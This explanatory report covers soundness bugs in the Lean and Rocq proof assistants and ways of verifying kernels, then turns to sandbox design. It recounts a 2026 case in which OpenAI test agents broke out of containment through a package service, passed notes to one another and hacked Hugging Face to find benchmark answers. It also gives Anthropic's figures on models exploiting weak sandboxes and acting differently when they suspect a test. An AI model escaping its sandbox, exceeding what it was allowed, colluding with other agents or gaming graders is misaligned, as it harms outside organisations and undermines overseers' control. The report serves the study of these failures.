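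These numbers do not show that Lean is safer than Rocq. Expert hints direct a search to particular places, so the count depends partly on what the experts knew about each system. The kernels also do different work. Rocq's kernel checks whether a recursive definition is certain to finish, while Lean translates such definitions into a simpler form before its kernel checks them. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that no flaws exist, and by the end of August people had found several in Lean's official kernel.

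The old rate for Rocq also measured how often people noticed flaws, not how often programmers introduced them. Some of the seven flaws may have been there for years. If so, a second search of the same length would probably find fewer.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has found a counterexample, despite extensive testing.

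On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture was false. The proof contained no marked gaps, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the official kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

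The bug was in the code for inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build a value. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A nested inductive type refers to itself inside another type, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles a nested type by first generating a simpler auxiliary type. Under certain conditions, part of the original definition disappeared during this step and the kernel never checked it, so someone could put an expression there that broke Lean's rules.

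Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a larger value, nanoda did not check the name of the value's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's maintainer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. In the part of the definition that the official kernel did not check, the false disproof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

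Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

Lean's front end would have caught the bad expression, so the proof bypassed it using metaprogramming, code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the kernel. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming, but Lean's creator, de Moura, called this misguided. An attacker could still write the compiled proof files by hand or alter the computer's memory, and the kernel's guarantee should not depend on other code blocking bad proofs.

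According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug worked even with comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof outside the reach of the submitter's code. The notes advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

### More flaws in Lean

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found in Lean that summer, usually with AI.

| Flaw | How it came to light | Effect on other checks |
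|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, fixed 22 July | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| Official kernel, fixed 28 July | Kumar's false Collatz disproof | Comparator and lean4lean were affected, but nanoda was not |
| Several more in the official kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with an AI specialized in cybersecurity | Nanoda caught them all |
| Memory fault in Lean's runtime | Later release notes do not name a finder | Kernels that do not use the runtime were not affected |

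Hulin's bug added little to an attacker's options. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), malicious code could exploit it only from inside the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. A later set of release notes distinguishes bugs of this kind from those that survive when Lean exports a proof. Bugs that survive export can affect comparator too, unless the user also runs a checker such as nanoda.

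The memory fault was in software that the official kernel depends on. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data, so that it can free the memory when none are. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a program could push this count past its maximum and make Lean reuse the memory too early. According to Lean's release notes, someone could have extended this into a proof of False, and older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, can also cause wrong results in rare cases.

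Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security notices, quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." More cases followed, and on 24 August he published a second postmortem, on the wider hunt for soundness bugs in the kernel.

### CVE numbers for soundness bugs

That same day, Red Hat, which distributes Linux, recorded two soundness bugs in Rocq under CVE numbers. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, which companies use to track flaws in their software. Until then, bugs in a proof assistant had mostly mattered to the people who wrote proofs with it.

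In the first case, Rocq let a user switch off a consistency check for one part of a file. The check should have come back on at the end of that part, and Rocq reported that it had, but it stayed off in the kernel. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) listed no fix at the time.

The other bug was in the guard checker, the part of Rocq's kernel that rejects recursive definitions that might never finish. The checker did not examine certain calls between definitions that refer to one another, so it accepted a definition that never finished, which made it possible to prove False. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) traces the bug to version 8.20, when the system was still called Coq, and says Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it.

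Listing a theorem's assumptions exposes the false proofs from Trail of Bits and DeepSeek, but it would not have revealed either bug. In both cases, Rocq listed no assumptions for the proof of False.

Lean's Collatz bug also has a CVE number, CVE-2026-72844. vuln.today's *Lean4* attributes it to two related defects in Lean's kernel, whereas de Moura describes two unrelated bugs in two programs. Red Hat and vuln.today both rate the flaws they list as medium severity. That may be reasonable for a typical company, which loses nothing when someone proves False. The same flaw could be much more serious for a company that uses a proof assistant to decide which AI-written programs are safe to run.

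### Whether a second kernel helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), two days after Gopinathan's report. Supporters of Lean's design argue that storing a proof lets an independent program recheck it. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. In the Collatz case, nanoda had failed too.

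De Moura drew the opposite conclusion from the same case, arguing that independent checking still worked because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

Later evidence mostly supports de Moura. Two days after Paulson's article, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug Selsam found. The memory fault did not affect nanoda. Paulson had not known of cases like these, but the people who found them were looking for bugs, so nanoda has yet to catch a false proof that somebody was trying to pass off as real.

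A second kernel also helps less against a deliberate search than against accidents. Suppose one bad proof in 1,000 gets past each of two kernels, and their bugs are unrelated. An accidental bad proof then gets past both about one time in a million. But someone who can test each kernel separately needs only about 1,000 tries to find a bug in each, or 2,000 in all. They must then combine both bugs in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. Each extra kernel makes this harder, and fixing any one kernel can block the attack.

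The kernels may also share bugs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes.

### What belongs in a kernel

Paulson also criticized Lean's kernel for doing too much. Systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle start from a few basic principles and build inductive types and recursive functions on top of them. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in it cannot make the system accept a false theorem, because the small kernel checks all of it. Lean and Rocq put more of these features in the kernel. Paulson pointed out that the Lean bug seemed to come from nested inductive types and that several earlier Rocq bugs had come from recursive functions.

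The record of 2026 fits this criticism well. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, and one of the Rocq bugs with a CVE number was in the check on recursive functions. Lean's developers have partly accepted the criticism. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make kernels easier to write, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

In August, Breitner released *lean-inductive-models*, a tool that builds any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the right rules. This resembles what Paulson recommends, although Breitner thought people had exaggerated the danger of nested types. The theory had always seemed plausible to him, and he thought the risk came from complicated bookkeeping in the code.

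Paulson recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness. He conceded that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and that somebody might find a serious new one at any time. The counts from 2026 cannot show which design is safer, because searchers may have put much less effort into the HOL systems than into Lean.

He was also right that stored proofs can be enormous. But they let strangers check a proof without running its author's code, which was useful in November.

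### Whether agents exploit Lean unasked

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls it a theoretical worry that an AI agent might try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. He says he has seen only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. In March, de Moura had written that AI companies' systems sometimes do try.

The public cases from the summer support Breitner. Stérin, Hulin and Selsam were all looking for bugs. Lean's release notes credit Kumar with discovering the Collatz bug, which suggests that he knew what his proof relied on.

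The DeepSeek case of 2025 is harder to classify. Some of the model's proofs exploited a flaw in Lean, possibly by accident, and nobody had asked it for invalid proofs.

De Moura and Breitner could both be right, because they may have seen different things. An AI company can see millions of attempts during training and publish none of them. An outsider sees only the proofs that a company or a user releases, usually chosen because they looked good. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence about released proofs but weak evidence about training.

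### Verified kernels

Lean's developers responded to the summer's bugs by encouraging people to write more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, which collects kernels and tests for them, had 36 kernels by December. It now includes tests based on the Collatz bug. But a kernel that passes every test can still contain a bug that nobody has thought to test for. Breitner thought the real solution was a verified kernel, one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

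Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, but in July 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thought completing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the work to take a few more months.

At the end of July, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step. Whenever the program replaced one expression with another, it would also prove in a simple version of set theory that the two had the same meaning. This would show that each proof it accepted was valid, but not that the program was correct in general.

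After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to build and keep track of many extra statements, and repeat checks only to get enough information for its own proofs. Breitner abandoned it, but *lean-inductive-models* began as a by-product of this attempt.

His next kernel, con-leche, avoids that overhead because its proof covers the checking algorithm as a whole. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

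### What "proven consistent" means

The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each Lean type and a member of that set to each value of the type. A statement is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type, so the proof must correspond to a member of the statement's set. The set for False has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

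This rules out bugs in the checking algorithm that would let a false theorem through. It also answers the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might contradict one another even if they were implemented perfectly.

But the theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind has to assume something from outside.
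- The proof itself is valid. Lean's official kernel checked it, which is slightly circular because con-leche exists partly to guard against bugs in that kernel. Anyone who doubts the result can recheck it with another kernel.
- The compiler and runtime turn con-leche's source code into a program that behaves as the code says. Con-leche runs on Lean's runtime, where people found the memory fault.

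Breitner dealt with the last of these by having AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime could make con-leche accept a false proof, but Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug. However, both kernels use the same algorithm and rely on the same set theory, so their agreement is no further evidence that the algorithm or the set theory is sound.

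The theorem also covers only what con-leche accepts, and does not promise that it will accept every valid proof.

A single Lean command now exports a project's proofs and checks them with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory. The whole process runs in a sandbox.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and many results about prime numbers depend on it. Few people could have read even a small part of the code before forming a view of the proof.

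The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It goes through Buzzard's four questions. The theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust the author's wording. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools, comparator and a similar feature of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including con-leche, con-ron and the official one, had accepted the proof.

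The kernels read an exported file that contained no code to run, so a malicious program hidden among the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the checks he ran with Claude Code on the day of the release. The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. The official kernel, which uses only one thread, was still checking the file that evening. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, though five calculations exceeded its default step limit and had to be rerun with a higher one.

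The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36 neither accepted nor rejected the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) explains that they stopped because the proof contained a kind of inductive type they did not support. Stopping is the safe response for a kernel of this kind when it meets something its own proof does not cover. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and theorems) in the file.

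Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits reported in September. A proof that used the fault would depend on an extra axiom. Sutherland's log shows that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, so its proof did not use the fault.

Future proofs may be too large for these checks. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If the exported file grew in proportion, it would be about 3.6 terabytes for a billion lines. He says the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far, and that they will need a more compact format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

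### A bet on the next false proof

After the Collatz case, two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-written false proof would fool Lean's experts. To count, the proof must be published within a year and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and the error must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours. The proof may exploit a bug or have a subtly wrong statement. The loser will pay a charity the winner chooses.

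The bettor who expects such a proof works in computer security and formal verification. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a program can score the answers. He thinks this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and that it would be naive to expect Lean to be an exception. He thinks such cheating may have happened already, since he does not know whether OpenAI's researchers were looking for every bug they found or noticed some when a model cheated.

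He also doubts that a quick expert review would catch a well-hidden flaw. Unfamiliar code is hard to read, and some attacks don't depend on a mistake in the code. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored nearby.

His opponent writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. He also expects people to find more bugs and models to exploit them, but he doubts that a false proof could survive two days of close inspection. Lean lets a programmer examine a proof at almost every stage, and a trick that gets past a kernel often fails elsewhere. If someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source text, Lean's front end rejects it immediately. Experts can also load an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and test it there without running the author's code.

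He argues that code able to interfere with Lean is easy to notice, because it has to use a few unusual functions that a text search can often find. A malicious author can hide one suspicious step behind another, but the second step will also look odd to someone who knows Lean well.

The size of AI-written proofs worries him more. An expert can read a short file closely, but a small trick could be anywhere in 100 million lines. He also concedes that he gave little thought to false or misleading definitions in the trusted statement. A proof that depended on one could lose him the bet even if every kernel worked perfectly.

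## Sandboxes: fences against accidents and real security boundaries

Checking a Lean proof can involve running its author's code, so comparator builds each submission in a sandbox. An AI agent that writes a program and immediately runs it needs a sandbox too, because nobody has read the program and it can do whatever its environment allows. How well a sandbox contains a program that repeatedly tries to escape depends largely on where the sandbox enforces its limits.

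### Four places to enforce a limit

A program normally reaches files and the network by sending requests, called system calls, to the operating-system kernel. This kernel controls the hardware and is unrelated to a proof kernel.

A sandbox inside a language runtime, the software that runs programs in a particular language, checks requests before they reach the operating system. It can set very fine limits, such as letting one library read a folder but not letting another library read it. But the program and the checks share memory. The runtime's developers have to guard every function that leads to a file or a network connection, and a single unguarded function or memory error can let a program bypass the checks.

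An operating-system sandbox puts the checks in the kernel. For example, an administrator can run a program under a user account that owns no files, or give the kernel a list of system calls to refuse. The program cannot skip these checks because it can reach the disk only through the kernel. The sandbox is secure only if the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and Linux has more than 300 system calls that could contain one.

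Containers use kernel features to give each program its own view of the files, processes and network. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a program that takes control of the kernel can reach the other containers. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says "Containers don't contain" and gives kernel vulnerabilities as the reason. It adds that user namespaces, a common extra protection, may make the problem worse.

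A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program called a hypervisor shares out the real hardware. A program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, although stripped-down "micro" versions have narrowed the gap.

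Whichever of these an owner picks, someone still has to decide which other computers the program may contact, because even a perfect virtual machine cannot stop a program from misusing a service it has permission to use.

### Node.js's seat belt

Normally a Node.js program can do anything that the person running it can do. If that person adds the option `--permission`, the program starts without access to most files, the network or other programs, and further options restore whatever it needs:

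```
node --permission --allow-fs-write=/tmp/ cleanup.js
```

If a mistake in a variable points `cleanup.js` at the user's photographs instead of the temporary files it should delete, Node.js blocks the deletion and reports an error. A program can also drop a permission while it runs, for example by reading its settings at the start and then giving up permission to read them again.

Node.js's *Permissions* documentation calls the permission model a "seat belt" that stops trusted code from changing files by accident. It also warns that the model "does not provide security guarantees in the presence of malicious code". Node.js's security policy is to trust any code it is asked to run.

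The documentation lists several gaps. Node.js follows symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other files, even when they lead out of a permitted folder. The file limits cover the standard file functions but not necessarily others, such as the database module. A restricted program can also make another Node.js program running under the same user account open its debugging interface. The developers consider this consistent with their threat model and leave the operator to separate the two programs with operating-system tools.

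These gaps don't matter much to a careless user, who would have to stumble on one while making a mistake, but an agent that needs a forbidden file to finish its task may search for them. When Node.js refuses a request, the error message includes the missing permission and the file. A programmer needs that information to correct the settings, but an agent can also use it to look for another function that reads the same file.

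### Java and Python abandon in-language sandboxes

Java's designers tried to contain malicious code inside a language runtime, with the bytecode verifier and the Security Manager. Before a library function did anything sensitive, the Security Manager checked that every function in the chain of calls leading to the request had permission. An applet therefore could not get a trusted library to read a private file for it.

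But trusted libraries sometimes have to do things their callers aren't allowed to do, such as reading a font file to draw some text. Programmers marked these places by hand, and marking one wrongly could create a security hole. About a thousand functions in Java's own libraries had to make permission checks. Researchers and criminals kept finding ways out of the sandbox, and in January 2013 the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

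Browsers later dropped applets, which removed the main reason for the Security Manager. Few people used it on servers, where it was slow and hard to configure. Java's developers deprecated it in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025. They recommended isolating the whole Java runtime from outside, with containers or hypervisors.

Python's developers gave up sooner. In 2003 they disabled `rexec`, a module for running untrusted code that had been included since early versions, because it had security holes they could not easily repair. Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, later spent about three years on another attempt, pysandbox, and declared it broken by design in 2013. Python lets a program inspect almost any object and move from it to related ones, so untrusted code could usually find the functions that a sandbox tried to hide. The trusted core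 also included the main part of the Python interpreter, more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere in it could be enough to let code escape. Each repair removed more of the language, until ordinary programs no longer ran. Stinner recommended running Python itself inside a sandbox instead.

Web browsers run strangers' JavaScript all day inside a language runtime, but browser makers do not rely on the runtime alone. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, notes that the makers of such modern sandboxes assume someone will eventually break them, so they add further layers to limit the damage. Chrome, for example, also runs its JavaScript in restricted operating-system processes.

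### Microsoft's list of security boundaries

*Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the security boundaries and features that Microsoft has promised to defend. It defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to release a security update for a reported flaw if the flaw breaks the intent of one of these boundaries or features and is serious enough.

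Microsoft's list of security boundaries includes the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel, between one user and another, and between a virtual machine and its host. It leaves out the separation between an administrator and the kernel, because an administrator already controls the computer. It also leaves out Windows Server containers that share a kernel. Microsoft tells customers who run mutually hostile programs side by side to give each container its own virtual machine.

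Some familiar protections are on neither list. Microsoft classes User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program changes system settings, as defence in depth. A way around it may be a bug, but Microsoft does not promise a security update to fix it.

A boundary on the list can still fail, and researchers have escaped from virtual machines. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for reports of serious flaws in its hypervisor, which gives people a reason to look for them. Node.js's documentation, by contrast, already warns that malicious code can get around its permissions, so someone who finds a way to do this has only confirmed the warning.

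### OpenAI's test environment and the package service

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

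Each attempt ran in its own container, with no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with prohibited sites, and to let staff trace network activity to a particular model. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated".

The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside the research environment. Agents requested packages from it, and it fetched them from the internet. The isolation thus depended on this one service fetching packages and nothing else. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and got it to send other requests for them.

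The same service let the agents communicate, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Agents in separate containers could all write to it, and some began leaving notes there for others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents in the week from 7 to 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Many agents could then use a flaw that one had found, so the search went much faster than separate attempts would have.

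Two agents also took control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. When one of them tried to connect to the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

### What the agents were looking for

The agents were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym, and inferred that Hugging Face might store them. They got in by combining login credentials that people had accidentally left in public places with new flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

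Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that spent longer on a task were also more likely to join the discussion.

The break-in did not raise most of the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these agents had already obtained the right flag by a shortcut. They kept looking for genuine solutions because they had read ExploitGym's public code and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this.

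### Eleven days to an alert

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July problems were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
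| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the two cases the next day |

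The agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. Testing resumed on 7 July, and they were back on the internet the next day. The decisive alert came 11 days later, nearly eight weeks after they first got out. Hugging Face's staff had detected the intrusion into their systems and stopped it six days before the alert, which came from later activity inside OpenAI's network.

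OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models that use tools, and reports that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied this case closely, and another escape might not trigger the same monitor.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it is unflattering to the company.

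### Cheating or going rogue

Newspapers said the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker, adding that its way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the model had behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, not that it had malicious goals of its own. He did not accept that the system had simply done what it was told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

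The messages and reasoning that OpenAI later published fit Hobbhahn's description best. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". So at least some agents had considered the limits of the task before they crossed them. But they were trying to pass the test, and nothing OpenAI published suggests a wider plan against the company.

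An agent's goal helps to predict when it will test its sandbox. An agent that wants to escape might try at any time, whereas one that wants to finish a task has most reason to try when honest methods fail. The attempts were concentrated on unsolved tasks, which fits the second description. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts, which may have contributed.

Outside experts also criticised the sandbox. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, considered the testing itself normal but thought OpenAI should have cut the environment off completely from the outside world, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of the setup. Horatau, a security engineer, saw the incident as an ordinary failure of separation, in which every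 agent could reach a shared component with network access in an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code.

The critics have the better case on the sandbox's design. OpenAI says, correctly, that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. But it was testing the models' ability to find and exploit flaws, and a large package server is likely to contain some. A better design may not be enough in future. Axios reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

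### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another around the whole computer cluster. Further controls should stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI says the new design accounts for the possibility of an agent taking over any single program, service or machine.

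The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June alert might well have stopped the test. OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away copies of it.

High-risk programs can still use a cached internet service when a particular job needs it. This is a sensible compromise because many research tasks need something from outside, but it leaves a shared service between the agents and the internet. In May, agents used an earlier service of this kind to set up relays on Hugging Face. Fewer ways out remain after OpenAI's changes, and their security is now more important.

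Instructions can reduce the number of attempts to break a sandbox, but they do not make the sandbox harder to break. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in the best case.

### Test environments left open

Sometimes an agent can reach outside systems without having to break its sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

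Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because that search left out some tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the same four cases and no others as serious. A simple check before each test, such as trying to open an outside website from within the sandbox, could have caught the original mistake with far less work.

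The AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, its usual practice at the time, in a routine test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). The institute no longer allows internet access in such tests by default.

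### Anthropic's test of a weakened sandbox

Anthropic also measures how readily its models exploit a weak sandbox. It deliberately weakens one and counts the scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the results Anthropic released in November 2026.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
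|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A few dozen scenarios would be enough to show a drop as large as the one from 39% to about 3%. The gap of 0.2 percentage points between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means very little by itself, because Anthropic would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish it from chance.

A low rate can still produce many incidents. If a model misused a weak sandbox in 3.1% of tasks, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%. The rate in ordinary work may be much lower, because ordinary tasks probably present fewer temptations than a test designed to include them, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

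The test also doesn't measure whether a model could escape from a good sandbox. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to escape. Someone who deliberately uses Mythos 5.2 to attack a sandbox benefits from the greater ability, and the 3.1% figure offers no protection. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had already shown some of that ability. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, and rated the incident low severity.

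Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, a judge model found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

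A model might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, in which case 3.1% is too low. It might also take more liberties because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models broke into real systems after being told that nothing in the test was real.

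## Spreadsheets: protection against slips

Excel's cell locking is similar to Node.js's seat belt. It keeps people from typing over a formula by mistake, but Microsoft does not promise that it will stop someone who wants to get past it.

### Locks, validation rules and check cells

A spreadsheet cell holds either a typed-in value or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. If someone types a number over a formula, the cell may look the same as before, but it no longer updates when the other cells change.

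Excel marks every cell as locked by default, but the lock has no effect until somebody protects the sheet. The owner first unlocks the cells that other people should fill in, then turns on protection, with or without a password. Microsoft's *Protect a worksheet* says that this "isn't intended as a security feature". The same page begins by describing protection as a way to prevent accidental or deliberate changes, so a reader could easily expect security from it. Microsoft's *Protection and security in Excel* warns users not to assume that a password makes a workbook or worksheet secure.

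*Description of Office features that are intended to enable collaboration*, an older Microsoft page, gives the threat model for features such as locked and hidden cells, which work correctly among people without malicious intent. Locking a cell only sets "a guideline for others to follow", and Microsoft considers such a feature to be working as intended even if a malicious user gets around it. By contrast, Excel encrypts the contents of a file that needs a password to open.

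Data validation limits what people can type into a cell, for example to a date in 2026 or a name from a list. Excel can refuse a bad entry or merely warn about it, but validation does not stop someone from pasting one in. When a formula cannot produce a result, Excel shows an error value such as #DIV/0!, which spreads to the cells that depend on it. Users can also add check cells, whose formulas compare two figures that should agree.

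### Panko's work on error rates

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades collecting studies of spreadsheet errors. Much of this research appeared at the yearly conference of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. The studies include field audits, in which inspectors examine spreadsheets that organisations use, and laboratory experiments, in which volunteers build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer.

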